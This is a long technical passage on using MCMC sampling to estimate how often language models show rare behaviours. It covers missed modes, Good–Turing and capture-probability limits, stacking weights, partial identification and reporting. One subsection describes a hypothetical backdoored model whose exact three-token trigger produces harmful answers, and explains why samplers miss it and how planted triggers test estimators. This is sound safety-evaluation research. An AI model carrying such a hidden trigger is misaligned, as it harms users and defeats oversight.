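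Because the cut points are random, the start of an answer rarely changes. An answer of 679 tokens takes four blocks, or 40 proposals, and on average only about one cut falls within the first ten tokens. If the opening words commit the answer to one approach, the chain gets about one chance to try another, and it may reject it. The mix of approaches across many answers therefore depends heavily on the first drafts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the important choices occur at a few clustered positions where the model is uncertain, so uniform cuts waste effort elsewhere and mix poorly where the modes diverge. Its sampler concentrates proposals at those positions.

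Talwar and colleagues ran such chains for 400 steps and plotted the log probability. As α increased, the chains moved less, and the acceptance rule came close to accepting only more probable texts. They also tested *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster alternative that extends many partial answers at once, copies those with high weights and drops others. With 64 partial answers, the ESS fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each reset, and the final answers shared only six distinct beginnings. Their log probabilities were nearly equal because the answers were near-copies of one another.

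The accuracy gains do not show that the samplers reached their target either. Talwar and colleagues tried a simple rule. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers and duplicates them. On one model, this rule solved 70.0% of the competition problems, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

They then trained a model to match the power distribution directly. When they started from a base model without instruction training, the trained model collapsed into very short completions. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers tend to be less probable, and raising the probabilities to a power widens the gap. For example, suppose a useless short answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and no full solution has a probability above 1 in a trillion. With α = 4, the short answer has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶. The weights of all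 the full solutions add up to at most 10⁻³⁶, because each weight is the solution's probability times at most (10⁻¹²)³, and the probabilities sum to at most 1. The short answer outweighs all the full solutions combined by a factor of at least 10²⁰.

A chain that only ever produces full solutions would then have an ε of almost 1, yet give better answers as a result. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the existing samplers avoid the collapse because they do not converge. Their trained model is an imperfect reference, however, because the divergence they minimized is only log 2, or about 0.69, for a model that reproduces half of the target exactly and omits the rest. The collapse is good evidence that short completions are highly probable under the target, but it does not establish their exact share.

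*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) applies parallel tempering to this problem. If the flattest chain uses a power of 1, its target is the model's own distribution, which can be sampled directly, without a chain. But the short answer in the example would still take about 10,000 draws to appear.

### Repeated runs with the same error

Parulekar and Liu search over activations instead of prompts. Activations are the internal numbers from which the model computes its next-token scores. They fit a simple probability distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, then estimate how often a draw from that distribution would produce the rare token. To do this, they raise a score threshold in stages and run MALA chains at each stage.

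Some estimates were more than a thousand times too low, even though the runs looked good by the usual standards. Five repeated estimates for each of 264 targets typically agreed to within about 25%. The chains accepted close to the intended 57% of proposals. In the runs examined, draws became roughly independent after 9 to 13 steps, and each stage had 900 steps. Differences between repeated runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors on a logarithmic scale.

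Wu and Hilton blame the fitted distribution rather than poor mixing, and a further test supports this. On prompts made of random hexadecimal characters, they counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With a normal distribution, the estimates for 92% of the 12 tokens tested were that low. The figure was 8% with their default distribution, which has heavier tails, and about zero with still heavier tails. The chains may therefore have sampled their target well, but the target differed from the distribution of real activations. Wu and Hilton found the errors through their counts. The diagnostics would also have looked good if every run had missed a separate region of activations.

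### A behaviour behind three tokens

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when the prompt begins with one exact sequence of three tokens. Any other opening gets an ordinary answer, even if two of the three tokens are right. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ openings, so a proposal that picks all three tokens uniformly at random hits the right sequence with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If eight chains make a million proposals each, the chance that any of them finds it is about one in 16 million.

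Editing one token at a time would help if partial matches raised the score. If the chain kept every correct token, it would need about 275,000 proposals on average, with 50,000 for the first token, 75,000 for the second and 150,000 for the third. But if partial matches don't affect the score, the chain is no more likely to keep a correct token than a wrong one, and its chance of proposing the full sequence is again 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step.

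Reweighting the target does not solve this. Suppose the user multiplies the probability of every prompt that causes the harmful answer by 10¹⁵. Those prompts now make up 89% of the target's probability, but the chains still never reach them, so all eight give an estimated rate of zero. R-hat for the prompt's log probability can be close to 1, because the chains move freely among the other prompts. R-hat for the behaviour is undefined (zero divided by zero), because every draw scores 0. The draws would be the same if the model had no trigger, as with the two targets in the earlier proof.

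For prompts with uniformly random openings, the omitted rate is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so leaving it out hardly changes the average. The omission matters if someone who knows the sequence uses it, because the model then gives the harmful answer every time.

The assumption that partial matches give no signal is strong, because the gradient in a real network might respond to a partial match even when the answer does not change. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case where a search would be hopeless, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone who knows how the model works can estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

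Researchers can test these estimates on models with planted triggers. Whoever trains the model chooses the trigger sequence, so they can calculate its probability under any prompt distribution and check whether an estimator recovers that probability without being given the sequence. As with other planted modes, success is weak evidence that the estimator would work on triggers that are harder to find, such as one that gives no signal for partial matches.

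## What can repeated starts say about modes not yet found?

Draws from one mode contain no information about the others, but repeated random starts can provide some. If eight chains started at random points all settle in the same mode, starting points that lead elsewhere are probably not very common. A user can quantify this without knowing how many modes there are.

The capture probability of a mode is the probability that a chain started by a given rule ends up in it. It depends on the rule, the sampler and the target. If the starts are independent and each chain ends up in exactly one mode, each chain is like a draw from a list of modes with unknown probabilities. A mode with capture probability q escapes n starts with probability

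(1 − q)ⁿ

If a tenth of all starts lead to a particular mode, four chains will all miss it 66% of the time, eight chains 43% of the time, and 100 chains about 3 times in 100,000. The user needs 29 chains for a 95% chance of finding that mode, and 299 chains for a mode reached from only 1% of starts.

The chains must be independent draws from the list of modes. Chains that all start from one checkpoint are not independent, and a hundred of them count as little more than one. The user also has to recognize when two chains are in the same mode, for example from their pairwise R-hat. For neural networks, this comparison should use the networks' outputs, so that equivalent copies of a network count as one mode.

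### When every chain lands in the same mode

Suppose all n chains end up in one mode, A, and let u be the total capture probability of all the other modes. The first chain only identifies A. Each of the other n − 1 chains then had a probability of 1 − u of landing in A, so all of them did so with probability (1 − u)^(n−1). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives a 95% upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/(n−1))

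The limit is 63% for four chains, 35% for eight and 3% for 100. Agreement among four chains therefore does not rule out a starting rule that leads to other modes more than half the time.

Setting the first chain aside corrects for the fact that the user did not name A before the run. Counting all n chains would lower the limit for four chains to 52.7%, but that limit would be wrong too often. Suppose two modes each capture 47% of starts and a third captures 6%. All four chains land in the same mode 9.8% of the time, almost always in one of the two large ones. The other modes then capture 53% of starts, which is above the reported limit. The limit would therefore be wrong nearly twice as often as the intended 5%.

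For large n, the limit is close to the one given by the rule of three. If an event never happens in k independent trials, a 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 chains, k is 99 and the rule gives 3.03%, while the exact limit is 2.98%. With four chains, the rule gives 100%, so the exact formula is better for small n. The rule also applies to an answer that a language model never gave in k independent outputs.

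Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, addresses a more general version of the problem of choosing the event after seeing the data. The method gives intervals for the probabilities of symbols that did not appear in a sample, and these intervals do not widen as the number of possible symbols grows. That is useful for modes, since nobody knows how many there are. But the intervals limit the probability of each unseen mode separately, so the total could still be large. For example, 500 modes that each capture 0.1% of starts would together capture half of them.

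### When the chains find several modes

The Good–Turing estimate of the total capture probability of the modes that no chain found is the share of starts that found a mode seen only once. If eight chains find three modes, with five chains in the first, two in the second and one in the third, the estimate is 1/8, or 12.5%.

The method comes from wartime codebreaking. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that German operators of the Enigma cipher machine chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick entries that someone had used before. Alan Turing wanted to know the probability that the next entry would be one that had not yet appeared. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

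In *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, Hsu (2025) explains the formula as leave-one-out cross-validation. Each start is left out in turn and checked to see whether the other n − 1 starts found its mode. They missed it exactly when that mode was seen only once. The fraction of starts whose mode the others missed is the Good–Turing estimate, so on average it equals the unseen capture probability after n − 1 starts. As an estimate for n starts, its bias is at most 1/n.

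Being right on average doesn't help much when there are few starts. Suppose there are two modes, each of which captures half of the starts, and the user runs four chains. There are three possible outcomes:

| Split of the four chains | Probability | Good–Turing estimate | True unseen capture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 and 2 | 3/8 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 and 0 | 1/8 | 0% | 50% |

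The Good–Turing estimate is zero in the one case where a mode is missing, and it is above zero only when none is missing. With two or more chains, the estimate is always zero when they all agree, so the 63% limit is a much better guide in that case.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate from n starts is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 100 starts, the typical error in the worst case is about 8 percentage points. No other estimator can do much better, because they also prove that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least 0.25/n, which gives a typical error of about 5 points with 100 starts.

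McAllester and Schapire turned the estimate into an upper limit that holds whatever the list of modes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen capture probability is at most

G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

where G is the Good–Turing estimate. Their proof treats common and rare modes separately. For modes with capture probabilities of at most 1/n, changing the result of one start can change the unseen total by at most 2/n, so this total rarely strays far from its average.

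For a 95% limit, the added term is about 9.2/√n. With fewer than 86 starts, the term exceeds 1 and the limit is useless. The term is 0.92 with 100 starts and 0.09 with 10,000. McAllester and Schapire were interested in how fast the error shrinks for large samples of words, and their limit is not much use for a few dozen chains.

A user can get a tighter limit by dividing the starts into two groups. With 100 chains, the first 50 supply a list of modes and the other 50 test it. The argument is the same as before, except that 50 chains supply the list instead of one. If no test chain finds a new mode, the 95% limit on the combined capture probability of all unlisted modes is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. If one test chain finds a new mode, the limit is 9.1%. The user has to fix the division before the run. Someone who keeps adding chains until 50 in a row find nothing new can't use the 5.8% figure,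 because a long enough series of starts will contain such a streak by luck.

### A prior over the number of modes

Researchers in optimization met the same problem when they looked for the lowest point of a function with many local minima. In the multistart method, a program picks random starting points and runs a local search downhill from each. However many searches it has run, another start might still find a new minimum. In *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987) treated each search as a draw from an unknown list of minima, just as we have treated chains and modes. They first tried to estimate the number of minima by maximum likelihood, but the estimate was infinite for every possible outcome.

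They therefore used a prior. Before any search, every whole number of minima is equally likely, and for a given number, every combination of capture probabilities is equally likely. If N searches have found w minima, the expected total number is

w(N − 1)/(N − w − 2)

and the expected capture probability of the unseen minima is

w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1))

The first formula requires N to be at least w + 3. Neither formula depends on how many times the searches found each minimum. If four searches all find the same minimum, the expected total is 3 and the expected unseen share is 1/6, or about 17%.

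This average looks far more reassuring than the 63% limit, but mostly because that limit is an upper bound. The posterior probability that there is only one mode is 1/2. The other half is spread over all larger numbers, with so long a tail that the number of modes has infinite variance. The unseen share therefore has a 50% chance of being exactly zero and a density of 1 − u for u between 0 and 1. The chance that it exceeds x is (1 − x)²/2, which is 5% when x is 68%, so the Bayesian upper limit for four chains is a little higher than 63%.

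With more chains, the prior makes a much bigger difference. The table gives the results when every chain lands in one mode.

| Chains | 95% limit without a prior | Expected unseen share | Posterior probability that nothing is missing | Bayesian 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 17% | 50% | 68% |
| 8 | 35% | 3.6% | 75% | 24% |
| 40 | 7.4% | 0.13% | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.02% | 98% | 0% |

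After 40 chains agree, the Bayesian limit is exactly zero. That zero comes from the prior, which gives a single mode as much weight as any other number of modes. The starts alone could not justify a limit of zero, however many there were, because they would almost certainly all miss a mode with a small enough capture probability.

The prior also assumes that if there are many modes, their capture probabilities are usually not very unequal. With ten modes, it gives four chains only a 1.4% chance of all landing in the same one, so their agreement is strong evidence against ten modes. For someone who expects one dominant mode and nine that are hard to reach, the same agreement would be little evidence against ten modes.

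When four chains agree, the expected unseen share depends strongly on what the user believes about the number of modes. It is 17% under the prior, 33% if the user is certain that at least one other mode exists but otherwise accepts the prior, and 64% if the user knows that there are exactly ten modes. Boender and Rinnooy Kan recommend the uniform prior only for users who know little or nothing about the function.

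They also derived rules for when to stop searching. The simplest stops when the expected total number of minima, rounded to the nearest whole number, equals the number found. This takes eight searches if they all find the same minimum, and 233 if they find ten. Four other rules balance the computation needed for more searches against the loss from missing something. In tests on seven standard functions, the number of searches had to roughly double for each new minimum. On the function with ten minima, three of these four rules stopped too early, and the fourth went on for about twice as long as necessary.

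### How many chains are enough?

A user planning a run can assume capture probabilities and calculate how many chains would find every mode. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) does this for modes that differ in their outputs. For three modes with assumed capture probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, its formula gives 1,274 chains for a 99% chance of visiting all three.

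The direct calculation gives a much smaller chance of missing a mode. With 56 chains, the chance of missing the 8% mode is 0.92⁵⁶, or 0.9%, and the chance of missing either of the others is negligible. The formula of Wiese and colleagues is so cautious because it uses only the average number of chains needed to see every mode, about 13 here, and an average puts only a weak limit on how often many more chains are needed.

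The assumed probabilities matter more than the choice of formula. If a fourth mode captured one start in 10,000, even 1,274 chains would miss it 88% of the time. Wiese and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume a small number of modes because methods that explore only one region of the weights often predict well. This success is some evidence that extra modes rarely improve predictions, but weak evidence about how many modes there are. In one of their experiments, a network with three hidden units had three modes representing different explanations of the data, and a method restricted to one mode would have captured only a third of this variety.

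A single visit to a mode may not be enough either, because an isolated chain may have failed to mix. Gu and colleagues therefore want at least two chains in each mode, which takes at least 2M chains for M modes. Running only 2M chains rarely achieves this. With five equally likely modes and ten chains, the chance that every mode gets exactly two is about 1.2%.

They also give the expected number of chains that are alone in their mode. If each of M modes captures a share 1/M of the starts, this number is

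n(1 − 1/M)^(n−1)

If each chain is equally likely to end up in any of five modes, the expected number of chains alone in their mode is 1.3 with ten chains, 0.3 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. Each of these chains has found a mode seen only once, so dividing the expected number by the number of chains gives the expected Good–Turing estimate of the probability that another chain would find a new mode.

Each chain also has some risk ξ of disagreeing with all the others because of sampling trouble. The chance of at least one such chain among n chains is 1 − (1 − ξ)ⁿ. With a 2% risk per chain, that is 18% for ten chains and 87% for 100. If the user counts failed chains as modes seen once, the Good–Turing estimate will be too high. But discarding every lone chain always sets the estimate to zero, so the user should look at each one before deciding whether to discard it.

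Gu and colleagues suggest plotting the number of groups of agreeing chains against the number of chains, and treating a plateau as a sign of reliable identification. We would be careful with this, because if the number of chains rises from 20 to 40 and no new mode appears, the 95% limit on the capture probability of the remaining modes is still 14%, even if the user planned the extra 20 chains in advance.

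### Capture probability and target mass

All these limits concern capture probability, which is different from the missed mass ε. Starting points and basins of attraction determine how often chains enter a mode, but its height and volume determine how much of the target's probability it holds.

If two normal peaks in ten dimensions have equal height but one is half as wide as the other in every direction, the narrow peak has (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the wide peak's mass. Yet half of the chains might end up in each peak if the starts are spread over both sides of the trough between them. A user who took the chain counts as weights would then give the narrow mode 50% of the probability, when its true share is about 0.1%.

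The opposite error is worse for someone who relies on agreement between chains. If the narrow peak were 1,024 times as tall, each peak would hold half of the mass. Suppose that chains find the narrow peak only if they start very close to it, and that its capture probability is proportional to its volume. It would then capture about one start in 1,025, and a hundred chains would all land in the wide mode 91% of the time. The user could correctly report that other modes capture at most 3% of starts while missing half of the target.

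To convert a limit on capture probability into a limit on missed mass, the user needs a constant C such that the target's density is nowhere more than C times the density from which the user draws the starts. If chains stay in the mode where they start, missed modes with total mass ε capture each start with probability at least ε/C. So ε is at most C times the limit on capture probability. With C = 10 and 100 agreeing chains, a 3% limit on capture probability would become a 30% limit on missed mass.

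C is usually enormous. Bayesian users often draw starts from the prior, and if the prior is normal with standard deviation 1 in ten dimensions and the posterior is a normal peak with standard deviation 0.1, C is at least 10¹⁰. A smaller C requires a distribution of starts that already resembles the target. The user also can't know C without knowing how high the target density is in places that no chain has visited.

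A mode's capture probability equals its mass when the starts are independent draws from the target. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (Braams, 2026) refines the Good–Turing estimate for samples from a discrete set by using the unnormalised probability that each draw also reveals. This could help with outputs drawn directly from a distribution, but not with chains that stay in the first mode they reach, because the number of chains in a mode then does not reflect its mass.

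### Weighting the modes that were found

Even if the chains have found every mode, pooling their draws gives the modes the wrong weights when no chain moves between them, as with the three chains at +5 and one at −5. A mode's correct weight is the integral of the target's density over that mode, divided by its integral over the whole space. A chain that stays inside the mode doesn't directly provide the integral over that mode.

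Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, propose choosing the weights by how well the combined draws predict data. The user first runs many chains from dispersed starts and checks with split R-hat that each has settled. Chains that agree can then be grouped. For each group k and each data point yᵢ, the user calculates pₖ(yᵢ), the probability density that the group's draws give to that point when it is left out of the fit. Stacking chooses weights wₖ that are at least zero, add up to 1 and maximize

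Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ))

The user doesn't have to rerun the chains for each omitted point. Draws that fit yᵢ well appear more often in the sample because yᵢ was in the data, so dividing each draw's weight by the probability it gives to yᵢ approximately removes that point's influence. The method also smooths the largest weights, which would otherwise make the result unstable.

Stacking weights depend much less on the starting rule than chain counts do. Three chains in one mode have no more influence than one chain there, apart from the effect of a weak prior that keeps the calculation stable. This is an improvement when the goal is to predict new data of the same kind, but at least one chain still has to find each relevant mode.

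Stacking weights can be very different from the modes' posterior probabilities. Suppose there are 100 data points and two narrow modes with equal prior probability. Mode A gives a density of 0.3 to 51 of the points and 0.003 to the other 49, and mode B does the reverse. These densities multiply across the points, so A has 100², or 10,000, times the posterior mass of B. But stacking gives A a weight of only about 0.51, because B predicts 49 of the points much better.

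Yao and colleagues report a similar case with 100 simulated points from two heavy-tailed clusters, centred at −10 and +10, and a model that allows only one cluster. Almost all of the posterior probability was in one mode, which described half of the data. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52 and predicted much better. They see this as an advantage because a posterior with several modes is often a sign that the model is wrong. But they say the stacked result may differ from the exact posterior average, even with unlimited data. Stacking weights therefore don't estimate the share of the posterior's networks that behave in a certain way.

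Stacking also has little basis for weighting two modes that predict the data equally well. McCoy and colleagues' networks scored about the same on ordinary test sentences but very differently when subject and object were swapped. If two such modes gave the same probabilities to every ordinary example, any division of the weight between them would predict those examples equally well. The weights would then depend on the weak prior, which favours groups in proportion to their effective sample sizes, and these grow with the number of chains in each group. The estimate for swapped sentences would again depend on where the chains started. When the target is a distribution over prompts, stacking may have no data to predict.

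Yao and colleagues acknowledge that another mode may remain undiscovered after any number of runs. They add chains until the stacked predictions stop improving, and compare this criterion with earlier stopping rules for random searches, including one by Finch, Mendell and Thode from 1989. Those rules follow the capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. The older rules are based on finding new points in parameter space, so a search on a neural network, which has many equivalent parameter settings, would continue almost indefinitely. Tracking predictions avoids this, but the search may then miss modes whose predictions differ only on inputs that were not checked.

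## How should an estimate be reported when coverage is unknown?

Running chains from many starting points puts an upper bound on how often a chain would reach an undiscovered mode, but not on how much probability the mode holds. Users therefore often have no defensible value for the missed mass, ε, at the end of a run. The draws still support an estimate for the modes the chains visited. We would report that estimate with its random error and state separately how far the unvisited modes could move it.

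### An estimate for the visited modes

Suppose chains sample questions about medicines, and a language model recommends an excessive dose in 0.1% of its answers. If the effective sample size for this behaviour is 100,000, the MCSE is √(0.001 × 0.999/100,000), about 0.01 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 0.08% to 0.12%.

The claim "The model recommends an excessive dose in 0.1% of cases" covers the whole target distribution. The draws support only a narrower claim: "On questions in the modes that our chains visited, the model recommended an excessive dose in 0.1% of cases (MCSE 0.01 percentage points)." Readers can then see which questions the figure covers and that nobody measured the others.

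MCMC users have often left out even the random error. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, checked the 2006 issues of three statistics journals and found that only three of the 39 papers using MCMC directly addressed the Monte Carlo error. They want every estimate reported with its Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE), because saying that the sampler "converged" gives readers far too little information to judge the estimate. In one of their examples, the true value is 2. A chain of 1,000 steps that started nearby gave 2.003 with an MCSE of 0.055, while one that started far away gave 13.06 with an MCSE of 11.01. Readers would need the MCSE to tell that the second estimate was unreliable.

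The MCSE also determines how many digits to print. By Flegal and colleagues' rule, the single digit in 0.1% is trustworthy if every value in the interval rounds to 0.1%. The interval here meets that condition because it lies between 0.05% and 0.15%. It does not lie between 0.095% and 0.105%, as printing 0.10% would require, so the report should give 0.1%.

Roy's table of ten regression coefficients, each with its MCSE, is a good model for this part of a report. The chain's multivariate ESS was 55,775, just above the 55,191 needed for the chosen precision. Doubling the precision would have required an ESS of 220,766.

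None of this guidance covers a missed mode, and Flegal and colleagues say that a valid MCSE requires a sampler that mixes well. In *Analyzing MCMC output*, Vats, Robertson and colleagues (2019) distinguish deciding whether the draws represent the target from deciding whether there are enough of them for a precise estimate. They think ESS and R-hat serve only the second task, although users often take R-hat as an answer to the first. In the conditional wording, the MCSE describes the precision, and the phrase "in the modes that our chains visited" leaves open whether the draws represent the target.

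### An interval that allows for missed modes

Let p be the rate of the behaviour in the visited modes and q the rate in the missed ones. As before, the true rate is (1 − ε)p + εq. Nobody has measured q, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the true rate lies between

(1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε

With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.00095 to about 0.051. Its width is ε for any p. The interval is very lopsided for a rare behaviour, because a missed mass of 5% can lower the rate by at most a twentieth but here could raise it about 51-fold.

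To include random error, the user calculates the lower end of the interval from the lower confidence limit for p and the upper end from the upper limit. The interval then runs from 0.076% to 5.11%. A hundred times as many draws would reduce the upper end only to 5.10%. If the user's limit on ε also holds with only 95% probability, the two 5% chances of failure could add up to 10%, so the combined interval is guaranteed only to contain the true value with at least 90% probability.

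Econometricians have studied such intervals for decades as partial identification. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if more than one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the observed data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems, which persist however large the sample is. For chains that cannot feasibly leave the visited modes, ε creates an identification problem, while the MCSE measures statistical imprecision.

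The classic example is a survey that some people do not answer. For answers on a scale from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width of the interval for the average as M − 1 times the share of missing answers. If 5% of people skip a five-point question, the width is 0.2 points. This interval is sharp, meaning no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions. The interval for a missed mode is also sharp, because the draws would be identical whether the model gave an excessive dose for every unvisited question or for none.

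*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a similar bound when predicting, from records of an old decision rule, how a new one would perform. If the new rule would take actions that the old rule never took, the records contain no outcomes for those actions, so the analyst substitutes the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

A survey agency can count the people who did not answer, and an analyst with the old decision rule can work out which actions that rule never selected. But MCMC users whose chains missed a mode do not know ε, so they must choose a value for it before the formula gives an interval.

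The formula also requires an outcome with known limits. If a score must lie between a and b, the width is ε(b − a). An answer's length has an upper limit if the software cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens, but a loss based on the logarithm of a probability has no upper limit. A missed mode with a millionth of the target's probability would add 10 to the average loss if the average loss within that mode were ten million. That value is absurd for most networks, but the draws cannot rule it out, so the overall average has no finite upper bound however small ε is.

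The median can have limits even when the average does not. Suppose the missed probability, ε, is 5%. The target's median then lies between the 47.4th and 52.6th percentiles of the visited modes. It reaches the upper limit if all the missed probability lies above it, because the half below must then come entirely from the visited modes (0.5/0.95). It reaches the lower limit if all the missed probability lies below it (0.45/0.95). The 99th percentile has no upper limit, because the missed 5% could all lie above every draw.

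### How much missed mass would overturn the conclusion?

Many estimates serve to show that a rate is below some tolerance t. The overturning mass is the smallest missed mass that could bring the true rate up to t. Setting (1 − ε)p + ε equal to t and solving for ε gives

(t − p)/(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and t = 0.01, the overturning mass is 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9%. Although the measured rate is only a tenth of the tolerance, unvisited modes with less than a hundredth of the probability could push the true rate above the tolerance. Using the upper confidence limit of 0.12% instead of p lowers the overturning mass to 0.88%.

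The overturning mass for this kind of conclusion is at most t, and it equals t when p is zero. So a run in which the behaviour never occurred can show that the behaviour's rate is below one in a million only if the missed mass is also below one in a million.

A lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs can be much sturdier than an upper bound. To show that it occurs in at least a share s of cases, the user needs (1 − ε)p to be at least s, so the overturning mass is 1 − s/p. With p = 0.1% and s = 0.05%, that is 50%. The same draws are therefore much stronger evidence that the model sometimes recommends an excessive dose than that it rarely does.

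These figures assume the worst case, in which the behaviour occurs every time in the missed modes. If there is a good reason to think that its rate there is at most q, the overturning mass becomes (t − p)/(q − p):

| Highest rate in the missed modes | Missed mass needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 47% |
| Below 1% | Impossible |

We recommend reporting the overturning mass whenever the user cannot defend a value for ε. Users can calculate it without assuming one, and it shows readers what they would have to believe to accept the conclusion. It is not an estimate of ε, so a small value does not mean that the conclusion is false. The user should choose t before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any estimate look robust.

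### Where could a value for ε come from?

An expert who knows the model could supply a prior for ε, though readers can dispute every part of it. Suppose the expert gives a 90% chance that nothing is missing and otherwise considers every ε from 0 to 20% equally likely. The probability that ε exceeds 0.9%, and so could overturn the conclusion, is then about 9.5%. A second expert who gives only a 50% chance that nothing is missing would put that probability at 48%.

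A prior on ε is also more contentious than a prior on a model's benchmark accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses uniform priors for accuracy because more opinionated ones can be arbitrary and introduce bias. With enough benchmark questions, the results outweigh any reasonable prior on accuracy, but more draws from the same modes barely update a prior on ε.

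The user could instead derive a limit on ε from stated assumptions. For example, suppose an exact formula or an independent calculation shows that the total mass of the unnormalised density is at most 1.02 times the mass in the visited modes. Then ε is at most 1 − 1/1.02, or about 2%. Readers can check whether the calculation covered the whole space, and if they accept the calculation, they must accept the limit.

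Some assumptions only restate the conclusion. For example, assuming a limit on R, the relative density error in Matsui Smola's bound, amounts to assuming a limit on the missed mass.

A sensitivity curve lets the user report the result without choosing ε. It plots the upper end of the interval against ε, which gives a straight line from p at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1. The line crosses the tolerance at the overturning mass. The arithmetic is indisputable, but readers may question the estimate of p or the choice of target. They may also object that the curve leaves them to judge how large ε is, which is the hardest part.

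Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes two ways to organize such an analysis. A sensitivity analysis starts from assumptions strong enough to give a single answer and then relaxes the doubtful ones, as the curve does when it moves away from ε = 0. Partial identification starts from the data alone and adds assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each narrows the interval. For the dosage example, leaving out random error, the second approach gives:

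| Assumptions | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| None about ε | 0% to 100% |
| ε is at most 5% | 0.095% to 5.1% |
| ε is at most 5%, and the rate in the missed modes is at most 10% | 0.095% to 0.6% |
| Nothing is missing | 0.1% |

As the table shows, a reader can conclude from the limit on ε that the rate is below 1% only if they also accept the limit on the rate in the missed modes. We would therefore always give the curve or the overturning mass, add a limit only when its premises have independent support, and label a prior as one person's opinion.

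### How this differs from error bars on model evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses a different source of error in language model evaluations, the choice of benchmark questions. It treats the questions as random draws from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions, so the standard error describes how much the score would vary with a different draw. Miller recommends printing the standard error below each score, together with the number of questions.

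Several questions about the same passage provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller therefore recommends reporting clustered standard errors, which account for this, and the number of clusters. On one reading benchmark, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one.

Both formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues show that the resulting intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which was designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. If a model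 has no failures in 100 questions, the Bayesian 95% interval for its failure rate extends up to 3.6%.

MCMC users face the same problem when a behaviour never occurs in their draws. The estimated MCSE is zero, and the ESS for the behaviour is undefined because every score is the same. One could use the ESS of a related quantity as the number of questions in one of these intervals, but should disclose the substitution in the report.

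*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides the closest parallel to a missed mode, in benchmarks whose questions come from a few sources. Qiu drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from question templates. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. The ordinary intervals had about the same width in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

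Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from a single software repository. Resampling whole repositories, a standard way to allow for clusters, gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Intervals that used the variation between repositories in earlier models' results contained the true score about 95% of the time. The information about other repositories had to come from outside the evaluated set, just as information about ε has to come from outside the draws. But Qiu had earlier results from all 12 repositories, while a user who suspects an undiscovered mode has no earlier results from that mode.

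If researchers estimate a behaviour by sampling network weights and testing each network on 500 questions, the report needs a standard error for the choice of questions and a Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) for the draws of the networks. Neither accounts for the behaviour of networks in a mode that no chain visited.

### A sample report

The report below is for an invented study of the dosage example, in which the chains found two modes. It concludes that the rate of excessive doses is below 1%, the tolerance the researchers chose before the run.

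| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Questions about medicines, up to 40 words long. The density is a fixed language model's probability for the question times a relevance score from a fixed classifier. |
| Behaviour | The tested model recommends more than the official maximum dose. It answers each sampled question once. |
| Sampler | Metropolis–Hastings, with a proposal to change one word per step |
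| Starting rule | Independent random draws from a log of real questions |
| Chains | 40 chains, each with 50,000 steps after a warm-up of 10,000 |
| Modes found | English questions (30 chains) and French questions (10 chains). No chain moved between them. |
| Evidence from repeated starts | The first 20 chains found both modes and the other 20 found no new one. The 95% limit on the capture probability of all other modes is 14%. This does not limit ε. |
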